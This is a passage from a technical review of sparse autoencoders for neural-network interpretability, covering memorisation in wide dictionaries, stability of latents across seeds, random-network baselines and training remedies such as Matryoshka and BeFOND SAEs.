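Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations of factors on artificial data, where they knew the true ones. Each input contains a few active factors with strengths between 0 and 1, and a fixed matrix mixes them into an activation with fewer dimensions than there are factors. Their simplest example has three factors and two dimensions. Factors 1 and 2 occur together in training, and so do factors 2 and 3, but factors 1 and 3 never do.

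An encoder can measure a factor perfectly in training and still fail when that factor appears with one it never occurred with in training. Suppose the three factors' directions lie at 120 degrees to each other, so they add up to zero. The responses of any linear read-out to the three directions then also add up to zero. To measure factor 1 correctly when factor 2 is present, a latent's encoder must respond with 1 to factor 1 and with 0 to factor 2, so it must respond with −1 to factor 3. This does no harm in training, because factors 1 and 3 never occur together and the ReLU turns negative values into zero. On an input with factors 1 and 3, the latent's strength is the strength of factor 1 minus that of factor 3, which is zero if the two are equally strong.

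Sparse coding avoids this problem by searching for the best strengths separately for each input. With the right three directions, the exact reconstruction with the smallest total strength uses factors 1 and 3 at their true values.

In the larger experiments, a classifier used the recovered strengths to predict whether factor 1 was above 0.5 on combinations absent from training. When sparse coding used the true dictionary, accuracy stayed at about 97% with up to 10,000 factors. When it also learned the dictionary, accuracy reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

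More data did not solve the problem for SAEs. In a setting with 100 factors, 10 of them active at once, sparse coding with a learned dictionary recovered the factors almost perfectly from only about 1,000 examples. Its score for matching the factors rose from about 0.5 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAEs scored well below sparse coding however many examples they had.

The experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* suggest that the problem lies mainly in the dictionary, although the calculation with three factors attributes it entirely to the encoder and the paper's introduction also calls the encoder brittle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that the SAEs had learned and replaced the encoders with a separate search for each input. This barely improved the recovery of the factors, because many of the directions were far from the true ones. Closing the gap that O'Neill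 and Klindt described between encoders and ideal codes would therefore not be enough.

The SAEs may have learned wrong directions partly because they tend to learn combined latents. A latent for factors 1 and 2 together is of little use when factor 1 occurs with factor 3. The distance from the true directions does not show whether this happened. Large dictionaries are also hard to learn with other methods. With 5,000 factors, the directions learned by sparse coding had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and sparse coding recovered the factors about as badly as the SAEs did. But its results on new and familiar combinations stayed close together as the number of factors grew, so a method can recover factors poorly without doing much worse on new combinations.

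Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts from natural text, so it is unclear how often SAEs for language models fail this way.

Some evidence from images supports the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues removed one Imagenette class, a fish called the tench, from the SAEs' training data, then used labelled pictures of tench to choose latents that could detect it.

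| SAE | F1 for tench, included in training | F1 for tench, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Latents learned from the other nine classes could therefore detect much of a class that the SAEs were not trained on. About 94% of the images that the ReLU combination picked out were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images. A single TopK latent scored 0.98 when the training data included tench, whereas the score of 0.80 without tench required the best combination of latents. Tench is also the easiest of the ten classes to separate in DINOv3's activations, so other classes might transfer less well.

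### Does transfer get worse with width?

Poor transfer would be a drawback of very wide dictionaries only if narrower ones transferred better, and the failures on new combinations don't show that they do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the number of latents and the number of true factors together. Having more factors also makes the problem harder, so their results don't isolate the effect of extra latents. The violations Dorrell found on French and German come from an SAE of a single width. In a related test, Dorrell looked in the reconstruction error for structure that the dictionary should have captured, and found problems on code across a range of SAE sizes.

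Olson and colleagues trained SAEs 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. For DINOv2, these had about 12,000 to 49,000 latents, so the widest had only about 24 training images per latent. That is far closer to one latent per example than in the dictionaries for language models, yet at all three widths the error on unfamiliar images fell in much the same way as more latents were active. There was no sign that the wider dictionaries reconstructed new kinds of image less well, although they could have stored some examples without this showing in the reconstruction error, as happened with digits.

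Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of dictionary widths, from 2 to 128 times the size of the activation, but used a less direct measure, the number of latents needed to detect an Imagenette class as well as possible. For TopK SAEs, L0 accounted for about 75% of the variation in this number and width for none. For ReLU SAEs, L0 accounted for 37% and width for 13%, and wider dictionaries tended to need fewer latents. Denser codes needed more latents per class, probably because each latent was broader and several had to fire together to exclude the other classes.

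Jiang and colleagues repeated the search task with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents for two Gemma models. Results improved with both model size and SAE width, and width had the larger effect. In another test, they added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary documents. An SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B found some of the combinations, though with a lot of noise, while one with 16,000 found none. The narrower SAE had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label, so its failure on this unfamiliar text came from having too few latents.

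## Do the latents describe the network, the data or the training run?

A latent can fire reliably on new text and still mislead a researcher about the network. Suppose a latent fires on one clause of a software licence wherever that clause appears. Tests on new text will confirm that the label "this licence clause" is correct. But the network may process the clause the same way as all other legal English, and the clause may have its own latent only because it is common in the SAE's training text. Training the SAE again from different random starting weights might not produce the latent either. A researcher who explains the network through such latents gets a separate explanation for each clause and cannot predict what the network will do with a new one.

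### Structure that the network does not use

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this problem affects any method that breaks up one layer's activations without using information about the rest of the network. They expect such methods to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations describe statistical patterns in the numbers, and one way to find them is to look for the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits. Features of the model are the quantities that the network's computations depend on. To find these, the researchers suggest looking for the set of features that gives the simplest diagram of which features influence which others.

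One of their examples is a network that computes something from two numbers, x and y. In all the data, the points (x, y) lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still follow a curve, and a researcher who finds this curve may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

In another example, the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents can tile this curve with 500 short pieces, as described earlier. The network may use 100 directions that distinguish most parts of the curve coarsely and a few important parts very finely. Because the SAE's loss does not depend on later layers, there is no reason for its pieces to match the network's directions.

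The mismatch can also arise from how networks compute. Suppose ten neurons approximate x², and later layers use only the direction in which the neurons' outputs add up to x². The activations also vary with x along other directions, and they don't show which direction the network uses, because that depends on the next layer's weights.

A datapoint feature is an extreme case of the problem in these examples, although none of them involves memorising. Such a feature describes one activation exactly, but that is no reason to think later layers treat the activation as a unit.

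### The giraffe in the drawing network

An earlier online comment illustrates the argument with a network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers. The commenter expects an SAE trained on the later layers to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one to learn "fat giraffe". These latents would be readable and would fire correctly on new requests, but the drawing layers only use the fifty numbers. Someone who set those numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would get a drawing of one, even if the training data contained no unicorns, and nobody could tell this from a list of animal latents.

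A reply pointed out that a language model performs a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An SAE trained on all of them has to divide its latents among the tasks. It may learn fifty latents for the drawing numbers, even though those fifty all fire together, because it has no room for a thousand for particular animals.

This defence depends on the dictionary being too small to hold the thousand animal latents. A wider dictionary has more room for them, and the sparsity penalty favours them, so the defence is weakest for very wide dictionaries.

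### Are several levels of detail a problem?

A reader of the Apollo Research post thought it overstated the problem, because analysing a computation at several levels of detail can be useful. If the network uses "red" but the SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can find the effect of "red" by combining the effects of those two latents. The reader also suggested that measuring how latents affect the network's output would largely deal with patterns that the network ignores.

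One of the post's authors answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, since they represent the activations without error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The author argued that if researchers have to study later layers to work out which combinations matter, breaking up the activations has not achieved its purpose. The reader replied that knowing which concepts a network represents, but not how it structures them, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all.

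As with the latents for "the" in different kinds of writing, combining works for split latents but not for stored examples.

### Two runs on the same data

If latents depended only on the network and the text, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were above 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

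Training more SAEs did not reveal a complete set of latents. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Other papers have made similar comparisons. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs for several language models.

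| Study | Model | Latents | Matched in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embedding model | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embedding model | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| *FaithfulSAE* | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 9–11% |

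The studies defined a match differently, but wider dictionaries tend to agree less. Width is not the only cause of low agreement. The SAEs in the last row were fairly narrow but trained on only 150 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with longer training.

If an SAE memorised every training activation, giving each its own latent, the data would determine the whole dictionary and every run would learn the same one. Low agreement between runs is therefore evidence against complete memorisation. An SAE that memorised only some examples could also show low agreement, because the seed might determine which ones it stored. But this is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because in the last row of the table about nine in ten latents had no match, even though the average latent fired about 730,000 times during training.

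Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima. They also found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs do. This fits the earlier point that many different dictionaries can have an equally low TopK loss, while an L1 penalty favours the most direct reconstruction.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about TopK. On activations from a language model, they reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired latents. This is not directly comparable with the 30% above, since an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below 0.7. They also adapt a theorem that two TopK SAEs must learn the same directions if both perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data and each possible reconstruction comes from only one set of k strengths. SAEs for language models always leave some error, so the theorem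 does not guarantee that they will learn the same directions.

### What the unstable latents respond to

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which latents fail to reappear. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

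Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the experimenters removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

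Most of the unstable latents are narrow but are not stored examples. On held-out text, they fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. A datapoint feature would fire far less often, though the average could include some latents that never fired.

Although individual unstable latents did not reappear, as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The SAEs may be describing the same space using different directions, just as two people can describe the same points on a sheet of paper using axes at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently found the other 80. Their latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs broadly agreed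 on where the plane was. This shows that the effect can occur, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

Different stored examples from one region would also cover the same part of the space, so the shared region is not evidence against memorising. The firing rates on held-out text and the effect of more training are better evidence. As training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, so a shortage of training data seems unlikely to explain all of the instability.

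When SAE width rose from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents rose in five of nine combinations of model and layer and fell in the other four. It rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M and fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained the result on about 2 million more tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its latents scored slightly higher for interpretability (0.85 against 0.82), though it did somewhat worse on two other benchmarks. Pooling should remove stored examples that only one run learned. It would probably keep a latent for a passage that appears thousands of times in the training text, because learning that passage lowers the loss in every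 run on the same text.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge latents by automated interpretability, in which language models write explanations of the latents and score them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores require a trained network. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations.

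For many models and layers, the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained network. The difference was larger in the smallest models than in the largest, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the activations no longer identified the word. An informal test reported in reply to the giraffe comment had found a clearer difference. Most latents in SAEs for a randomised Pythia-70M were unreadable, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token such as "man". Pythia-70M is the smallest model in the family, so the two results are compatible.

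Text is itself sparse because most words are rare, and Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that a random network can preserve or even increase this sparsity. An SAE can then learn readable latents from patterns in the text alone. They also found a difference not reflected in the scores, which is that each latent's activity was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens in random networks but was spread over more tokens in the later layers of trained networks. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network.

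Comparing seeds separated trained from random networks more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though automatic explanations could still score well.

A latent for the word "man" in a random network reflects the text, but like other single-word latents it also works on new documents. These experiments therefore show that latents can depend on the data without memorising any example. They also show that a high interpretability score is poor evidence against memorisation. For example, if a latent has memorised a licence, "the text of this licence" is an accurate explanation of it and will score well if the test sample includes copies.

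### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February 2026, keeps the trained network but makes part of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, they can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third version, the encoder weights are random and fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. The table compares BatchTopK versions with 73,728 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 latents active.

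| Version | Explained variance | Classification with one latent | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the most useful latent for a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

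The paper's claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is too strong. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, fully trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in explained variance in all 30 comparisons, in classification in 21 and in editing in 20.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to it. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, can also learn freely. The frozen-encoder version is the one version with random firing patterns, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

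On artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The test compared the latents only with the true features, so it does not show whether any of the remaining latents resembled training samples.

These results weaken a common reason for thinking that SAEs don't memorise. If dictionaries with random parts can do nearly as well on standard benchmarks, a good score is little evidence that the latents stand for general patterns. The results aren't evidence that SAEs do memorise, though, because a random direction is not a stored example. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement of SAEs themselves.

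### Text from the model and text from elsewhere

Training text that the language model does not handle well may also produce misleading latents. *FaithfulSAE* tried to avoid this by training SAEs on text that each model had generated itself, given only the start-of-text marker. It calls a latent a "fake feature" if it is active on more than 10% of a sample of random tokens. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake features in five of seven models.

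The differences were small. For Llama 3.1 8B, fake features made up 0.42% of the 16,384 latents (about 68) with the model's own text and 0.53 to 0.55% (about 90) with two collections that include web text. The measure also detects extremely broad latents, which fire on a tenth of random tokens, rather than memorised examples. A datapoint feature would almost never fire on random tokens, so it would never count as fake.

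Training on the model's own text had a mixed effect on agreement between seeds. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched across seeds with the model's own text, against 13 to 22% with three collections of instructions and answers. But in four of five models, the web collections gave better agreement than the model's own text. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text covered too little of what the models can do. In any case, an SAE can store passages from generated text as easily as from web pages.

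The comparison by Peng and colleagues is more directly relevant to memorisation. They trained SAEs for two embedding models on five different kinds of text, and 26% to 59% of latents matched between pairs of SAEs. For directions found by principal component analysis, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%. A latent that reappears after training on different text is unlikely to be a stored example, unless both collections contain that example.

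They also found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in every wider SAE they trained, up to 131,000 latents. In three hierarchies, such as places and species, the two widest sizes best recovered both the general and the specific levels. Dorrell's result that nested latents are unstable need not contradict this, because it is for the L1 loss, which penalises how strongly latents activate. The theory that Peng and colleagues tested has no such penalty and only limits how many latents can be active, so a general latent can stay active alongside a specific one if the limit is high enough.

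The latents that did not match across collections are harder to interpret, because some may be stored examples and others may stand for topics that one collection lacks. The seed also affects matching, since at 32,768 latents about 45% had no match even between SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds.

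## Which changes to training keep general latents in a wide dictionary?

As a dictionary widens, an ordinary SAE tends to split its general latents or leave gaps in them. A narrower dictionary merges features that a researcher wants to keep apart, and so does a wide one if too few latents can be active at once. Researchers have therefore tried changing the loss, the directions and the encoder instead.

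### When features outnumber latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features in *Feature Hedging*. Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent and a child that occurs only with the parent. Suppose 30% of inputs contain the parent alone, 10% contain both, and the constant b is zero. A latent that points along the parent misses the child on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, because it reconstructs the pair much better and the parent alone only slightly worse.

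A stronger sparsity penalty does not stop the parent's latent from mixing in the child feature, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the features are positively correlated but not parent and child, a strong enough L1 penalty can keep the latent to one feature. If they are anti-correlated, the latent takes on a negative amount of the other feature, and the penalty again makes no difference. Adding a second latent lets the SAE learn the correlated features correctly but causes absorption with a parent and child, so widening the dictionary can replace one fault with another.

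To measure hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy without the extra latents, on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, by containing parts of the features that the new latents represent, those parts should have moved out. The researchers measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, then subtracted the difference along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was most severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and was still above zero at 65,536. Some of the remaining difference may not be hedging, because learned directions lie where activations vary most, and old latents may change along those directions for other reasons.

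In Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents for an embedding model, one mixed latent fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Their SAE with 131,072 latents represents these with separate latents.

### When too few latents can be active

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a low L0 causes similar mixing even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. They made data from five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present at once. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first.

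A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 present. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Even so, the trained SAE at an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions (4.88). Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

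The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the latents' directions. Most features are absent from any one input, so most latents in a clean dictionary should have almost no component along a typical activation. Mixed latents have larger components. In the test with 50 features, a measure based on this idea was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. There may be no single L0 that suits every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become less mixed and others more mixed.

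A low L0 may also cause some of the splitting that researchers attribute to width. In an SAE with 512 latents, Peng and colleagues found a latent for strings that start with "a". It fired on at least 88% of the strings starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still fired on every "ah" string but on only 24 to 39% of each of the other groups, which had their own latents. A general latent for "a" returned in much wider SAEs, but these also had more active latents, with k rising from 32 to 128. When they used the larger k at every width, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths.

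Raising k, the number of latents that can be active at once, should also discourage memorising, because it reduces the benefit of replacing several latents with one.

### Making small dictionaries work on their own

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that the first latents in a dictionary must reconstruct activations without help from the rest. If x′ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

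Σₘ ‖x − x′ₘ‖²

For Gemma 2 2B, the sum covered five nested dictionaries with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same strength in every reconstruction that includes it.

Nesting limits absorption, as a small calculation shows. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the ordinary loss, the parent's latent fires at strength 1 − δ when the child is present, and the child's latent supplies the missing δ. Suppose a smaller nested dictionary contains only the parent's latent. Its reconstruction lacks δ of the parent feature, which adds δ² to the squared error. If both dictionaries have an L1 penalty with weight λ, absorption lowers the total penalty by 2λδ. The loss is therefore lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the parent's latent loses a tenth of its strength on these inputs, whereas under the ordinary loss it would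 not fire at all.

SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories gave the expected result. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for both names and also a general latent that still fired on them.

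On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents that share one first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Classifiers built on single latents were more accurate with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every benchmark, while other designs often got worse. The drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time.

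This loss should also weaken the reward for memorising, though not remove it. More than half of the latents (34,816) belong only to the full dictionary, so the smaller dictionaries do not restrict what these latents represent, and one of them could store a passage. However, the smaller dictionaries still have to reconstruct that passage, so their general latents must keep firing on it. The latent that stores the passage can only reduce the error they leave.

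The smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging makes a general latent's encoder respond to the child feature, while absorption makes the child feature suppress it. In their hedging experiments, Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each nested dictionary's loss its own weight so that these opposite effects could cancel. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

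For Gemma, the experimenters trained five nested dictionaries with up to 32,768 latents. The best results on several benchmarks came from giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which leaves the smallest with about a third of the full weight. Absorption stayed low. Larger weights did better on one benchmark, which tests removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, and the experimenters could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every latent.

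*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses information about the language model's output, which the ordinary loss leaves out, to choose which latents to keep. The method first trains a Matryoshka SAE and scores each latent in the smallest nested dictionary. On each token, it multiplies the latent's activation by the slope of the model's prediction loss along the latent's direction. The latent's score is a high percentile of these products, such as the 99th. The method then keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freezes their encoder weights and retrains everything else from scratch.

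After seven rounds, each a full training run with 65,000 latents, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. SAEs trained with the encoder weights of these latents frozen had less absorption and were better at changing one fact without affecting others, but automatic explanations became much worse at the lowest L0. When random weights replaced those of the 197 latents, the SAE almost stopped using the random weights during training, so the selected directions were useful for reconstruction.

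The selection excludes latents that store single examples only because it excludes all rarely active latents. If a latent is active on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, its 99th percentile activation is zero. This would exclude a latent for an uncommon chemical element as well as one for a single sentence. The method also doesn't stop the more than 65,000 other latents from becoming narrower.

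### Restricting the directions

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more stable between runs. They matched the latents of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for the vision model DINOv2. Their remedy is to build each direction from the training activations:

D = WA

Each latent's direction, a row of D, is a weighted average of the activations in the rows of A. The weights are in the matching row of W, and they are at least zero and add up to one. The resulting dictionaries were about as stable as those from older methods such as matrix factorisation.

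The earlier example of activations on a single line shows why this restriction can help. TopK SAEs can reconstruct those activations with many different pairs of latents. An average of points on the line is also on the line, so the restriction rules out every pair in which a latent points off the line. An average over many activations also changes little if a few of them are missing.

Tying directions to data allows the dictionary to become a lookup table, where each row of W puts all its weight on one activation, but does not force it to. With far fewer latents than activations, a latent has to help reconstruct many inputs, and an average of those inputs usually reconstructs them better than any one of them does. A very wide dictionary could still store examples, but they would be easier to find, because a researcher could look for rows of W with nearly all their weight on one activation.

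The restriction can also exclude correct directions. If everything red in the data has a shape, every average of red things contains some shape, and none is purely "red". Fel and colleagues therefore also tested a relaxed version, in which directions can move slightly away from the averages. This version reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Their experiments used vision models, so they do not show how well the method works on text.

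A simpler proposal is to penalise latents for having similar directions. Latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the underlying features are perpendicular and equally strong, whereas latents for "blue" and "square" have a similarity of zero and so would not be penalised. In one informal trial on an SAE with 8,192 latents for a one-layer language model, adding the penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 and raised the L0 from about 17 to about 18. The penalty therefore did little harm to reconstruction or sparsity, but the trial did not test whether it made the latents more general.

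Penalising similarity between every pair of latents takes much more computation as the dictionary grows, because there are about 34 million pairs among 8,192 latents and 2.1 billion among 65,536. Comparing each latent only with its nearest neighbours could reduce this. A larger problem is that similar directions can be correct, as they may be for the days of the week. The penalty also does little to prevent memorising, since two unrelated passages may share so few features that their activations are already almost perpendicular. Even without such a penalty, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower similarity between neighbouring latents than other designs.

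### Replacing the encoder

An ordinary encoder computes each latent's value from one fixed projection of the activation. If latents overlap, a latent for labradors may wrongly respond to the part of a poodle's activation that the two breeds share. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, an older method that picks latents one at a time.

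The method finds the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, and uses that inner product as the latent's strength. It then subtracts the latent's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent captures something else. This suits hierarchies in which parents are perpendicular to their children but siblings overlap. On artificial data with this structure, the learned directions reproduced both properties, while those of other SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. A researcher can also change the number of steps after training, and each extra step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. However, every step requires another comparison with the whole dictionary.

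Picking the best match first gives no protection against combined latents. In the dictionary with two axis latents and a diagonal one, the new point (2,1) has inner products of 2 and 1 with the axes and 2.12 with the diagonal, so the method picks the diagonal. It then adds the first axis latent at strength 0.5. If strengths cannot be negative, it must stop there with a squared error of 0.25, although the two axis latents could have reconstructed the point exactly. If a latent stored a copy of a whole activation, the method would always pick it first for that example, because no other direction can have a larger inner product with the activation. The latents of SAEs that use this method also match the true features in *SynthSAEBench* only weakly, which is another reason for caution.

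*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the encoder, but with a method that runs over several rounds, called BeFOND. It treats each latent as either on or off, and each round updates the probability that the latent is on. If one latent already accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents become less likely to be on. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a latent computed from one fixed projection cannot give the exact probability when directions overlap without being parallel.

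BeFOND also trains the latents' directions with natural gradients, which rescale the updates to compensate for how often each latent is active. In ordinary gradient descent, a latent that is active on one input in 10,000 is updated only on that input, so its direction improves very slowly. Under idealised conditions, natural gradients make the directions of rare and common latents improve at the same rate.

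Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. From the smallest width to the largest, the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent rose from 0.771 to 0.789 with BeFOND, but by only about 0.006 with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. On a test of changing one fact without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 at the largest width, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK.

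The ordinary SAEs may have gained little from width because 50 million tokens were too few for them. But BeFOND also did better than a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width trained on 8 billion tokens, which scored 0.774 for classification and 0.756 for editing. Its main disadvantage is the extra computation for repeated inference and more complicated updates. The classification differences are also small, and the results for dictionaries with random parts are a reason to interpret them cautiously.

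### Testing for stored examples

The main evaluations of these methods measure absorption, splitting, stability, classification, editing or the recovery of known features. None of them counts latents that fire on one training example and never on new data. Memorisation was also unlikely in most of the training runs. For example, the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma were trained on 500 million tokens and had 65,536 latents, or about 7,600 tokens per latent. With that ratio, even an ordinary SAE would probably have memorised few passages that appeared only once.

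BeFOND is the exception. At 524,288 latents, it had only about 95 training tokens per latent, far fewer than any of the large language-model dictionaries discussed earlier. It speeds up learning for rare latents, which could help them learn uncommon concepts but could equally help them fit single passages. On a million held-out samples of artificial data with 16,384 known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than other methods did. This is good evidence that it can learn rare patterns, but each latent had much less data in the language-model experiments.

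There is also no count of how many latents represent single training examples under the remedies from earlier sections: choosing the width by description length, pooling latents across seeds, and penalising each latent's largest activation.

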